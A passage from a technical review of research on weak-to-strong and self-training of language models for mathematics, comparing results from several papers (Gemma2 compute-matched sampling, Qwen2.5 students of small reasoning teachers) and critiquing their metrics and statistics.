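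Real training does better than this at first, because learning on one problem carries over to others. After one round, single answers from Prasad and colleagues' model were 61.03% accurate on GSM8K, well above the 51.80% the original model reached by voting over eight answers. The second round fits the idealised picture more closely. Single-answer accuracy rose to 63.91%, while the accuracy of the eight-way vote fell slightly, from 71.49% to 71.11%. On MATH, the vote's accuracy fell from 25.70% to 24.58%. The model's answers had become more uniform with each round, and a third round brought little gain.

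A stricter threshold helps only up to a point, as with Shi and colleagues' consistency filter. When Prasad and colleagues raised the minimum vote share on MATH from 10% to 50%, the number of pairs fell from 6,700 to 1,800, but the trained model's score rose from 15.44% to 17.36%. At 70%, the pairs were even cleaner, but only about 700 remained and the score fell to 14.76%, barely above the untrained model's.

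Errors can become entrenched in the same way outside language tasks. In *SemiSAM-O1* (2026), a medical image segmentation model repeatedly refined its own labels for parts of an image. Early rounds corrected the obvious errors, but from the third round on, errors in particular regions persisted.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses the weak model as the judge instead of the student. In one experiment, Mistral 7B learned from GSM8K solutions written by Gemma 2B. A second copy of Gemma 2B, trained to compare solutions, then chose between two solutions that Mistral had written. Mistral scored 35.9% after one round of DPO on these choices and 34.1% after four. When the pairs instead matched Mistral's new solutions with Gemma's original ones, much as Yang and colleagues had done, the score also fell,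 from 36.3% to 34.8%. Including a weak teacher's solution in the pair is therefore not enough if the judge often prefers the wrong one. DPO did improve the student when the judge could see the correct answers.

Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to a dilemma in setting DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is weak, the student can learn the judge's mistakes, but if it is strong, the student can't change enough to correct what it learned from bad solutions.

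Their alternative revises the training data in each round. They split the weak solutions into two halves and train one copy of the student on each. Each copy then writes new solutions to the problems in the half it has not seen. The weak judge compares each new solution with the existing one, and the researchers replace at most 15% of the solutions in a round. They then train a new student from the base model on the revised data. In the same experiment, this student scored 36.5%, 37.4%, 38.5% and 37.9% over four rounds, so the method helped for longer, but the score still fell in the fourth round.

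The split matters because a model tends to repeat what it has memorised about problems it trained on, including mistakes. Yang and colleagues' student lacks this protection because it votes on a set of questions that includes the ones it has just trained on, so some of its confidence may come from memorisation. Retraining from the base model also keeps one round's errors from passing directly into the next. The judge is still needed alongside both precautions. When Ye and colleagues swapped in new solutions without any comparison, performance fell on all their tasks.

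As another precaution, *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) keeps a running average of the student over many training steps and uses that averaged model to write the problems, check the answers and guide the student, so only improvements that last from batch to batch enter the next round. This should smooth out passing errors, but a mistake that the student makes consistently would survive the averaging as easily as an improvement.

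### Errors that more data does not remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, give a theoretical reason to expect a ceiling. They treat a model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", which for mathematics one can think of as different ways of approaching a problem. Showing the strong model some of the weak teacher's solutions shifts it towards the right approach, and it then writes new, refined answers. The probability of a refined answer *y* to question *x* is

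*q*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*) × *w*(*k* | *x*)

where the sum runs over the concepts *k*, and *w* is the weight that the model gives each concept after it has seen the examples. Suppose the right approach is to read every condition carefully, and the examples bring its weight to 0.8. The other 0.2 stays with a careless approach unless the examples rule it out completely. A student trained on refined answers to a million questions would learn this 80:20 mixture more exactly, but would not move beyond it.

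The theorem covers rewriting answers with weak examples in the prompt, which is how Yang and colleagues' first stage begins. It does not cover voting or preference pairs. These might reduce the weight on the careless approach, or increase it if that approach wins the vote. In a GSM8K experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the student, Somerstep and colleagues found that rewritten answers worked better than the weak models' own solutions but not as well as solutions from GPT-4o. They also construct a procedure that in theory removes the error by identifying the concepts separately, but they do not consider it practical for mathematical reasoning.

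Several later methods add a check that does not depend on the student's votes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model only writes critiques. The student answers a question, reads the weak model's critique and revises its answer. It then learns to produce, without the critique, the token probabilities it had when it could see the critique. Training uses a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct, which requires gold answers. After each pass through the data, the weak model writes new critiques of the student's latest answers.

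Even so, correct final answers did not guarantee lasting gains. With Qwen3-1.7B as the critic and Qwen3-4B as the student, average accuracy on 121 questions from GPQA rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after six passes, then fell to 39.26% after ten. The small training set of 129 questions may explain the decline as well as any flaw in the critiques would. The peak is also somewhat inflated, because it was chosen using the same 121 questions. Bad critiques could also do harm. In a separate test without training, Jin and colleagues gave a Phi-4 student critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, and its pass@4 on GPQA-Diamond fell from 74.75% to 68.18%.

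*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the method uses the student's own label. Otherwise it uses the weak teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This prediction is better grounded than a vote because the student learns it from correct answers in other datasets. With Qwen-1.8B teaching Qwen-14B on SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 88.1% with naive fine-tuning to 90.6%, against a ceiling of 93.4%. The main tests all used yes-or-no classification rather than written solutions.

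*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is right. For mathematics, the network learned from labelled MATH problems and then selected among the teacher's answers to a different, harder set of problems. A Qwen3-8B student trained on the selected answers of Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.6% on AIME problems, up from 18.9% before training. Students trained on other answers scored 26.0% with a random selection, 25.6% with the answers in which the teacher was most confident, and 27.4% with gold answers. The filter's advantage over random selection is small here, and selecting by the teacher's confidence was no better than selecting at random.

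With the same filter, repeated rounds of teaching improved results on chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues began with Qwen3-0.6B and used each trained student to teach a larger one, up to Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the test puzzles after this chain, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from Qwen3-0.6B. Without the filter, the chain reached 39.1% and direct teaching 38.1%. Each step also introduced a larger model, which doesn't happen when a student repeatedly judges its own work. Training the filters also required correctly labelled puzzles.

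## Gemma2-9B as a cheaper source of training data for Gemma2-27B

A weak teacher may be worth using simply because it takes less compute to generate data with it. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared training data from Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, giving each model the same amount of compute. They had an answer key, so they could throw out every solution with a wrong final answer before training.

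The case closest to weak-to-strong training has Gemma2-27B as the student. It is trained either on the 9B model's solutions or, as a self-training control, on its own. Both sets of solutions are checked against the answer key.

### Three solutions for the price of one

A model with *P* parameters needs about 2*P* arithmetic operations to generate one token, roughly a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. If it writes *S* solutions of *W* tokens to each of *n* problems, the total is

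cost = *n* × *S* × *W* × 2*P*

Both models work on the same problems, and Bansal and colleagues assume that their solutions are equally long. When the two costs are equal, *n*, *W* and the 2 cancel, which leaves

*S* (9B) ÷ *S* (27B) = 27 ÷ 9 = 3

For the same compute, the 9B model can generate three solutions for each one from the 27B model. The researchers call this compute-matched sampling. At their low compute budget, they sampled one 27B solution or three 9B solutions per problem, and at their high budget, ten or thirty. The problems were the 7,500 training problems in each of MATH and GSM8K.

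On MATH, the 9B model's coverage was 11 percentage points higher than the 27B model's at the low budget and 6 points higher at the high budget. On GSM8K, it was 8 points higher at the low budget and 1 point higher at the high budget.

Extra attempts can make up for lower accuracy. If the 27B model solves a problem 50% of the time and the 9B model 40% of the time, three attempts by the smaller model have a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of producing at least one correct solution, compared with 50% for one attempt by the larger model. With ten attempts for the larger model and thirty for the smaller, both are almost certain to solve the problem, which is why the lead shrinks as the budget grows. On a much harder problem, where the success rates are 5% and 1%, the larger model is more likely to find a solution at both the low budget (5% compared with 3%) and the high one (40% compared with 26%). The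 smaller model does better on hard problems only if its success rate is at least about a third of the larger model's.

Gemma2-9B was far above that threshold. A single 9B solution was correct on 27% of the MATH problems. Bansal and colleagues give the coverage of thirty 9B solutions as 43% in one place and 70.7% in another, but 43% fits the set of three solutions much better. If so, a single 27B solution was correct on about 32% of the problems (43 minus 11), only about five points more than a solution from the 9B model, which is a third of the size.

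The researchers also measured diversity, the average number of different correct solutions per problem. On MATH, it was 86% higher for the 9B data than for the 27B data at the low budget and 125% higher at the high budget. The 86% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The reported numbers make sense only if the average excludes unsolved problems, in which case the 27B model, with one attempt per problem at the low budget, had to score exactly 1, while the 9B model had three attempts and scored 1.86.

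The drawback of Gemma2-9B's data is a higher false positive rate, meaning that more of the kept solutions reach the correct answer through wrong reasoning. For example, one MATH problem asks for the probability that three dice multiply to 180. The dice must show a 5 and two 6s, which can fall in three orders, so the answer is 3/216, or 1/72. One generated solution claims that the dice must show 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, and then counts only three of the six possible orders. It also arrives at 1/72, so checking its final answer against an answer key does not reveal the errors.

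When the researchers rated 50 solutions from each model by hand, the 9B model's false positive rate was 7 points higher than the 27B model's on MATH and 2 points higher on GSM8K. The 7-point gap is only three or four solutions out of 50, so it could be chance. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, rated 500 solutions, its ratings showed a similar trend.

### The 27B student learns more from the 9B model than from itself

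Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned three students on each set of data: Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-27B and Gemma-7B, an older model that had written none of the solutions. The table gives the relative improvement in pass@1 from using 9B data instead of 27B data.

| Student | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
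| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | about equal |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

These are percentages of the score, not percentage points. The 27B student scored between 40% and 50% on MATH, so its gains there are about two points, or 10 to 12 of the 500 test problems. A difference that small could be luck in any one comparison, but the 9B data gave better results in eleven of the twelve comparisons and equal results in the other. Although the comparisons are not independent, because they share data and test problems, their consistent direction is better evidence than any single result.

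On Functional MATH, which restates MATH problems with new numbers, the advantage of the 9B data mostly disappeared for the 27B student. The two kinds of data gave similar scores, except that the 9B data had a 2% relative lead when the student voted over eight answers. Gemma-7B kept its full advantage on the same test.

The result charts show no score for the untrained students. Gemma2-27B probably benefited from training, since its single attempts at the training problems were right only about 32% of the time. But those attempts used random sampling, while in the final test the student always picked the most likely token, which usually raises the score. The size of the gain is therefore unclear.

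The results from a second pair of models, both from Meta, raise more doubt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 38.2% on 500 MATH problems after training on three solutions per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and 36.4% after training on one of its own solutions per problem. Before either round of fine-tuning, its single attempts had solved 49% of the training problems. The two sets of problems differ, and the model may have seen the training problems before, but both kinds of fine-tuning may well have made this student worse.

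The 3B teacher was hardly weaker than its student, either. With three attempts at each problem, it solved 67% of them and produced an average of 2.2 different correct solutions to each one it solved. That is about 147 correct solutions in 300 attempts for every 100 problems, or 49%, the same as the 8B model. An equally accurate teacher that costs less than half as much is useful, but this result provides little evidence about learning from a less capable model.

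### More solutions, not better ones

Most earlier comparisons used the same number of solutions from each model. When Bansal and colleagues did this with one solution per problem from each Gemma2 model, the result reversed, and all three students learned more from the 27B data. The 9B model's advantage therefore comes only from supplying more solutions.

To find out how the extra solutions help, the researchers trained each of three students on three versions of the 9B data for MATH. The smallest version came from one attempt per problem. Another came from thirty attempts per problem but kept only one correct solution to each, so it covered many more problems. The full version kept every correct solution from the thirty attempts. All three students did best on the full version and worst on the smallest, so covering more problems helped, and having several solutions to the same problem helped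 further.

The advantage also held with only 500 training problems. At the high budget, the 9B data gave relative gains of 12.9% for Gemma-7B, 11.4% for Gemma2-9B and 5.1% for Gemma2-27B. Extra solutions per problem seem especially useful to the smaller students when problems are scarce.

Splitting the budget between the two models did not help the 27B student. A mixture of five 27B solutions and fifteen 9B solutions per problem covered 68.8% of the problems, slightly less than thirty 9B solutions did. The mixture was also worse for training Gemma-7B and Gemma2-27B, though slightly better for Gemma2-9B. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a mixture of two styles may be harder to learn from.

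### Did the students learn the faulty reasoning?

A student could score well by learning to reach right answers for wrong reasons. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the fine-tuned students' own solutions to MATH problems, averaging the results of three runs. Students trained on the 9B data had about the same false positive rate as those trained on the 27B data, even though the 9B data contained more faulty reasoning.

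This is reassuring, but no person checked the students' solutions, and Gemini may miss some kinds of error. Its ratings of the training data were close to the human ones, which is some reason to trust it. The two data sets also differed by only a few points, so this was a much milder test than training on deliberately wrong traces.

### What happens without the answer key

Filtering against the gold answers removed every solution with a wrong final answer, which was more than 65% of the solutions from each Gemma2 model. Bansal and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment at the high budget with no filter, and again with a language model as the judge instead of the gold answers.

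In both cases, the 27B student did slightly better when trained on its own solutions than on the 9B model's, so the gain from weak-to-strong training disappeared without gold answers. The judges cut the share of wrong solutions to about 25%, but this did not restore the 9B data's lead. Gemini 1.5 Flash checked the 9B solutions and the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro checked the 27B solutions. Both judges are far better at mathematics than the Gemma2 models.

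Data from the cheaper model did stay ahead when the solutions came from Gemini Flash and Pro. The sizes of the Gemini models are not public, so the researchers matched prices instead of computation. In August 2024, a million output tokens cost $10.50 from Pro and $0.30 from Flash, so the price of one Pro solution bought 35 Flash solutions. When solutions were filtered by gold answers, the Flash data gave relative gains over the Pro data of 31.6% for Gemma-7B, 14.4% for Gemma2-9B and 10.9% for Gemma2-27B. Five Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of the cost of one from Pro, still gave gains of 19.1%, 9.8% and 5.7%.

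Flash data still beat Pro data without gold answers, whether the solutions were unfiltered or filtered by a judge. Between 40% and 48% of the unfiltered Gemini solutions were wrong, a much smaller share than for the Gemma2 models. Even so, Gemma-7B and Gemma2-9B learned more from five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem than from 35, probably because the larger set contained many more wrong solutions.

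However, the Gemini experiments are ordinary distillation, because even Flash is more capable than the Gemma students. They show that the cheaper of two strong teachers can be better value for money. Price is also a poor measure of computation because companies choose what to charge. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that reasoning models generate a varying number of hidden tokens before the visible answer. This makes it harder to compare models by price, because the price per token no longer gives the price of a finished task.

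The results on programming were mixed. Bansal and colleagues sampled solutions to 324 short Python problems from MBPP, kept the programs that passed the tests, and evaluated the students on a different set of problems, HumanEval. At the low budget, the two smaller students did better with the 9B data, but the choice of data made little difference to the 27B student. At the high budget, where both models covered about the same number of problems, Gemma-7B scored higher when trained on the 27B data, and Gemma2-9B scored higher when trained on its own. With so few training problems, the difference from the mathematics results may not mean much.

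### The costs that the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the computation used to generate solutions. At the low budget, Bansal and colleagues trained each student on the equivalent of 19,200 solutions, repeating the data several times. Training takes about 6*P* operations per token by the usual rule of thumb, three times as many as generation. Training the 27B student therefore took nearly eight times as much computation as generating its data. If the 27B model had written three solutions per problem instead of one, total computation would have risen by only about 23%. The same proportions hold at the high budget.

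In a project like this one, a cheaper teacher saves little, and it may be better to pay for more solutions from the stronger model. The saving matters more when the same data will train many students. Generation also tends to use hardware less efficiently than training, so it takes up a larger share of the time and money than of the operations.

Generation matters more in reinforcement learning, because the model needs fresh answers throughout training. Two methods from 2026 have a smaller model write some or all of them. *Jackpot* uses samples from Qwen3-1.7B to train Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning works best on answers that the model in training might have written, but the small model's answers become less like the large model's as the large one improves. *Jackpot* therefore rejects some of the small model's answers so that the rest are closer to what the large model would produce.

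In *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026), a frozen smaller model writes part of each GRPO group and the larger model writes the rest. The smaller model's share shrinks to zero over the early part of training, after which the larger model learns only from its own attempts. As in compute-matched sampling, the reason for using a smaller model is that it offers more variety for the same amount of computation. This variety also means fewer groups are wasted because every answer gets the same reward.

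The assumption of equal length is a bigger problem. It was reasonable for short solutions to MATH problems in 2024, but recent reasoning models differ greatly in how much they write. On the hard problems of *OckBench* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which uses 17B of its 397B parameters for each token, averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. By the 2*P* formula, the smaller model uses 2.3 times as much compute per attempt as the larger one, and about seven times as much per correct answer.

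The 2*P* estimate is also less accurate for long answers. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones through attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Kinetics* (2025) found that attention, not parameter count, becomes the main factor in compute when models generate long answers, and that earlier work had therefore significantly overestimated the effectiveness of small models.

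Having more solutions may also help less when the solutions are long. In the low-budget MATH experiment, filtering with the answer key left roughly 2,400 correct solutions from the 27B model and 6,000 from the 9B model. The student trained for the same number of steps on each set, which meant about eight passes through the 27B model's solutions and three through the 9B model's, and it did better with the larger 9B set. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite with long reasoning traces. For a fixed number of training steps, Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B did better on AIME and GPQA when they repeated a smaller set of traces than when they saw more traces fewer times. If that is typical, a cheaper teacher's main advantage, that it supplies more solutions for the same budget, matters less with today's reasoning models.

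### Cheap teachers in later experiments

No one appears to have repeated the full comparison on models that reason at length, with equal budgets and the strong student's own solutions as the baseline. Later experiments do test the broader idea that a weaker or smaller model can supply better training data.

Several papers support the idea that a weaker model can be a better source of training data than a stronger one. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (2024) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced better training data than the 70B and 405B versions, at a sixth of the cost of the 70B and less than a thirtieth of the cost of the 405B. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared two reasoning models as teachers, QwQ-32B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Models trained on QwQ-32B's outputs scored 2.6% higher on mathematics and 1.9% higher on code than those trained on R1's, although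 R1 is the better model on average and beats QwQ-32B by 23% on JEEBench, a set of difficult exam questions.

But *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found the reverse using questions from the same project. QwQ-32B produced the weakest students, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1 and the strongest teacher in the comparison, produced the best. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), a student of AM-Thinking-v1 scored 65.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, while students of Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.6% and 57.0%. The choice of teacher clearly matters, but a teacher's benchmark score does not reliably predict how well its students will perform.

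The size of the student matters too. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that very small students sometimes learned more from small teachers, but Qwen2.5-32B averaged 59.5% with a large teacher and 53.0% with a small one. This agrees with the result for Gemma2-27B when the numbers of solutions were equal. A strong student can easily follow a strong teacher's solutions, so it gains nothing from simpler ones unless there are more of them. But even a small student can benefit from a larger teacher. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), a 1.5B student gained more as its teacher grew from 7B to 32B within one family of models.

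Evidence from agents is also divided. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash produced more training examples of web browsing than Gemini 3 Pro (22,707 versus 16,353), partly because Flash's failed attempts ran longer, but Pro's smaller set seemed more useful. Flash succeeded on 17% to 53% of the tasks, depending on the environment, and Pro on 69% to 85%, a far wider gap than the one between the two Gemma2 models. But in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), which gave each teacher the same tasks and kept 8,100 successful trajectories from each, the students trained on the weakest teacher's trajectories performed best.

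Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with long reasoning traces in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 teacher models each write one trace per problem for 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five student models on each teacher's traces. Qwen3-14B averaged 76.8% on four mathematics tests after learning from Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 77.1% after learning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671B parameters. The small teacher therefore matched the large one with the same number of solutions, whereas Gemma2-9B had needed three for every one from Gemma2-27B.

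Yang, Lai and colleagues explain such results by how well the traces suit the student. A trace that the student can predict entirely teaches it little, and one that is too unfamiliar is hard to learn from. The best traces contain tokens that have a low probability under the student but still rank among its top candidates. The researchers measure this by dividing the average rank of a trace's tokens by their average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability), and a lower ratio is better. Across the teachers, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' performance after training. Computing it takes only one pass through the student and no answer key, so it could help in choosing a teacher that takes little compute to run.

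Qwen3-4B-Thinking is small, but it scored 87.3% on the same tests, ten points above the 14B student it had trained. A weak-to-strong test needs a teacher that also scores lower than its student, like the small models trained to reason at length in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025).

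## Small reasoning models as teachers of larger Qwen2.5 students

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yige Yuan, Teng Xiao and colleagues tested whether small models that have learned to reason at length can teach larger models to do the same. All the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and the base versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

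The teachers had between 0.5B and 14B parameters and came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which had trained ten base models with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with rewards based on gold answers. This training raised the 1.5B model's score on MATH from 29.6% to 59.0%. The 0.5B and 1.5B models also broke problems into subgoals four to five times as often as before and checked their work more, by GPT-4o's count.

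Yuan and colleagues had each teacher write one trace for every MATH training problem at difficulty levels 3 to 5. They made three datasets: all the traces, only those that reached the gold answer ("correct traces"), and only the rest ("wrong traces"). They then trained each student on one of these datasets with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because each teacher wrote only one trace per problem, its correct and wrong traces cover different problems, and the correct ones tend to be for easier problems.

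The traces are long only compared with older solutions. The limit was 4,096 tokens, and students trained on the 1.5B teacher's traces averaged about 1,400–1,600 tokens per answer on one test, up from 600–900.

### A student 20 points better than its teacher

The 7B student had two teachers that were no better at MATH than it was. The scores (in %) were:

| | 0.5B teacher | 1.5B teacher |
|---|---|---|
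| Weak teacher | 32.2 | 59.0 |
| Student, untrained | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Student trained on all traces | 52.0 | 71.2 |
| Student trained on correct traces | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| Student after its own reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 80.2 |

The 1.5B teacher solved 295 of 500 problems, and the student solved 301 before training. After training on the teacher's correct traces, the student solved 395. Reinforcement learning on the student itself, which takes far more computation, brought it to 401.

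The 1.5B teacher's students surpassed their teacher, although many researchers think distillation limits a student to roughly its teacher's level. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work for this limit and for the risk that a student overfits to its teacher's particular flaws. Training on all of the 0.5B teacher's traces lowered the student's score by 8 points on MATH and 9 on OlympiadBench. Training on only the correct traces instead raised its MATH score by 9 points.

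The larger students also gained from the 1.5B teacher, though they stayed further from what reinforcement learning could do for them. These are average scores (in %) over five tests:

| Student and teacher | Teacher | Untrained student | All traces | Correct traces | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 0.5B teacher | 21.25 | 30.71 | 31.79 | 41.65 | 49.32 |
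| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.86 | 30.71 | 45.57 | 50.76 | 49.32 |
| 14B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.86 | 35.91 | 42.62 | 47.06 | 54.71 |
| 32B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.86 | 38.92 | 45.41 | 50.93 | 59.57 |

On MATH, the 32B student did no better than the 14B student. Both scored 70.2% when trained on all the traces and 76.0% when trained on only the correct ones.

Yuan and colleagues also used the 7B and 14B reasoning models as teachers for larger students. But the 7B teacher averaged 50.47%, far above the untrained 14B and 32B students, so these pairs are ordinary distillation except that the teacher is smaller than the student.

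For comparison, the researchers also trained each student on LIMO, a small set of carefully chosen problems with high-quality solutions. The 7B student averaged 40.00% after training on LIMO, less than after training on all of the 1.5B teacher's traces. The 14B and 32B students did better with LIMO than with the full set of traces, but slightly worse than with only the correct ones.

### How low the untrained student's score was

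Part of the gain comes from a poor starting score on GPQA-Diamond, one of the five tests. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The untrained 7B student scored 14.14%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on the 1.5B teacher's traces, it scored 31.82%. This improvement accounts for 3.5 points of the student's 14.9-point average gain.

Results were similar on Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions. The 0.5B teacher got 9.93% of them right and the untrained student 13.60%. The student scored 26.84% after training on all the teacher's traces and 36.40% after training on only the correct ones, close to the 38.24% it reached with reinforcement learning. The student probably already knew much of the material and learned to work through a question and state an answer that the grader could read, since a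 teacher that got only about one question in ten right could hardly have taught it undergraduate science. The same teacher's traces lowered the student's scores on MATH and OlympiadBench, where it was already doing better.

A few worked examples in the prompt might have produced some of these gains without training, as they did with Llama2-70b, but the paper has no such baseline. The researchers also didn't train the students on the students' own correct solutions, which is the natural comparison for the 79.0% on MATH. The experiments closest to self-training used traces written by base models of various sizes. These traces helped the 14B student less than the reasoning models' traces did, which suggests that unfiltered self-training would not have been enough to produce the same gains.

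Yuan and colleagues also write that weak traces let a student acquire knowledge beyond what the base model had. Their experiments do not test this claim, because they scored only one answer per problem and so could not compare pass@k before and after training. Zeng and colleagues made this comparison for reinforcement learning and found that training Mistral-Small-24B raised pass@k by 13 to 30 points for every *k* they tried, up to 128.

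### The noise in a 40-problem test

The averages weight all five tests equally, although OlympiadBench has 675 problems and the AMC test, from a 2023 American mathematics competition, has 40. One AMC problem is therefore worth 2.5 points on that test and half a point on the average. With one randomly sampled answer per problem, I estimate that an average has a standard error of about 1.9 points, mostly from AMC, and that the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.7 points.

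By that standard, the 7B student's gains of 15 and 20 points with the 1.5B teacher are real, but its lead over reinforcement learning (50.76% against 49.32%) is not established. The researchers point out that the student outscored the reinforcement-trained model on AMC, 62.5% to 57.5%, but the difference is only two problems. Zeng and colleagues had scored the same reinforcement-trained model at 70.0% on AMC, with somewhat different sampling settings.

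The paper also reports some inconsistent figures. After training on all the 7B teacher's traces, the 14B student scores 80.0% on MATH in one table and 78.8% in another. Its average with correct traces is 53.53% in the text and 53.18% in the tables. The number of passes through the data is five in the main text and ten in the appendix. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but differences of a point or two between the students are weak evidence.

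### Reasoning gap recovered

The abstract states that weak teachers can recover "close to 94% of the gains of expensive RL". The figure comes from a measure that Yuan and colleagues introduce:

reasoning gap recovered = (trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (student after reinforcement learning − weak teacher)

For the 7B student on MATH, this ratio is (79.0 − 59.0) ÷ (80.2 − 59.0), or 94%, with the 1.5B teacher's correct traces. With all the traces, which requires no answer key at this stage, it is 12.2 ÷ 21.2, or 57.5%.

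Like performance gap recovered, the measure leaves out the untrained student's score, so it can make a drop in accuracy look like a fair success. Training on all of the 0.5B teacher's traces lowered the student's MATH score from 60.2% to 52.0%, yet the measure gives (52.0 − 32.2) ÷ (80.2 − 32.2), or 41%. Without any training, the student would have scored (60.2 − 32.2) ÷ 48.0, or 58%, on the same measure.

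Replacing the teacher's score in the formula with the untrained student's solves this problem. The 0.5B result becomes (52.0 − 60.2) ÷ (80.2 − 60.2), or −41%. The 1.5B teacher's result stays at 94% because that teacher and the untrained student had nearly the same score. But that is the best case on one test. With the same teacher's correct traces, the corrected measure on the five-test averages is 59% for the 14B student and 58% for the 32B student.

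The original formula also gives misleading results when the teacher outscores the reinforcement-trained student. On AMC, the 7B teacher scored 65% and the 14B student reached 60% after its own reinforcement learning. Training the student on all of the teacher's traces gave 57.5%, lower than both, yet the measure is (57.5 − 65) ÷ (60 − 65), or 150%. Training on only the correct traces instead raised the student's score to 62.5% but lowered the measure to 50%.

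Recovery percentages can also mislead when the gap between the teacher and the reinforcement-trained student is very small. The paper reports an average recovery of 108% for the 7B student trained on all the 1.5B teacher's traces, although that student scores almost four points lower on average than the one trained with reinforcement learning. The 108% is the mean of five ratios, including 240% on GPQA, where the teacher and the reinforcement-trained student were only 2.5 points apart.

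### Training on nothing but wrong answers

Traces that ended in a wrong answer still helped. The 7B student averaged 43.77% after training only on the 1.5B teacher's wrong traces, compared with 30.71% untrained, 45.57% with all traces and 50.76% with correct ones. (The text has the wrong traces "surpassing" the full set here, which the tables contradict.) On MATH it scored 70.2%, ten points above its starting score. The larger students, with larger teachers, showed the same pattern:

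| Student and teacher | Untrained | Wrong traces | All traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.71 | 43.77 | 45.57 | 50.76 |
| 14B student, 7B teacher | 35.91 | 50.28 | 50.02 | 53.18 |
| 32B student, 14B teacher | 38.92 | 55.94 | 58.73 | 59.83 |

This is very different from what Yang, Ma and Liu saw on MATH with Gemma-2b, where adding the wrong solutions to the correct ones lowered Llama2-70b's score to 10%. One possible reason is that the Qwen2.5 reasoning models' wrong traces are more useful, since a wrong final answer may follow long and mostly sound reasoning. There were also many wrong traces to learn from. Training on only the correct traces took about two fifths as long as training on all of them, so the 1.5B teacher probably got at least half of the training problems wrong.

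Yuan and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the answer, but their experiment can't separate the possible causes. The student could have learned from the correct steps in the wrong traces, from their layout, or just from seeing where the final answer goes. To separate these, researchers would need to corrupt chosen parts of the traces. Correctness still matters somewhat, since correct traces were the best on average for every student.

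The paper illustrates the lesson with one problem, and the example turns out to be less flattering than it looks. The problem concerns sequences of up to ten sets, each contained in the next and all drawn from the numbers 1 to 10. It asks for the last digit of the total number of such sequences. In a sequence of *n* sets, each number can first appear at any of the *n* steps or never appear, which is *n* + 1 choices. The count is therefore (*n* + 1)¹⁰, and the total over all lengths is

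2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + ... + 11¹⁰

which ends in 5. The weak teacher found this formula but took 5¹⁰ to end in 0, and so it answered 0. The trained student answered 5. Yuan and colleagues describe the student as keeping the teacher's structure while correcting its arithmetic.

But the student's formula is wrong. The student allowed each number only *n* choices, overlooking that a number may never appear, and added up 1¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ + ... + 10¹⁰. This sum has 1¹⁰ where the correct one has 11¹⁰, and since both terms end in 1, it also ends in 5. The student's solution is therefore a false positive. The teacher's solution was correct except for one digit. One example is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the researchers scored only final answers, so false positives count towards every student's score.

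### Reasoning training against size

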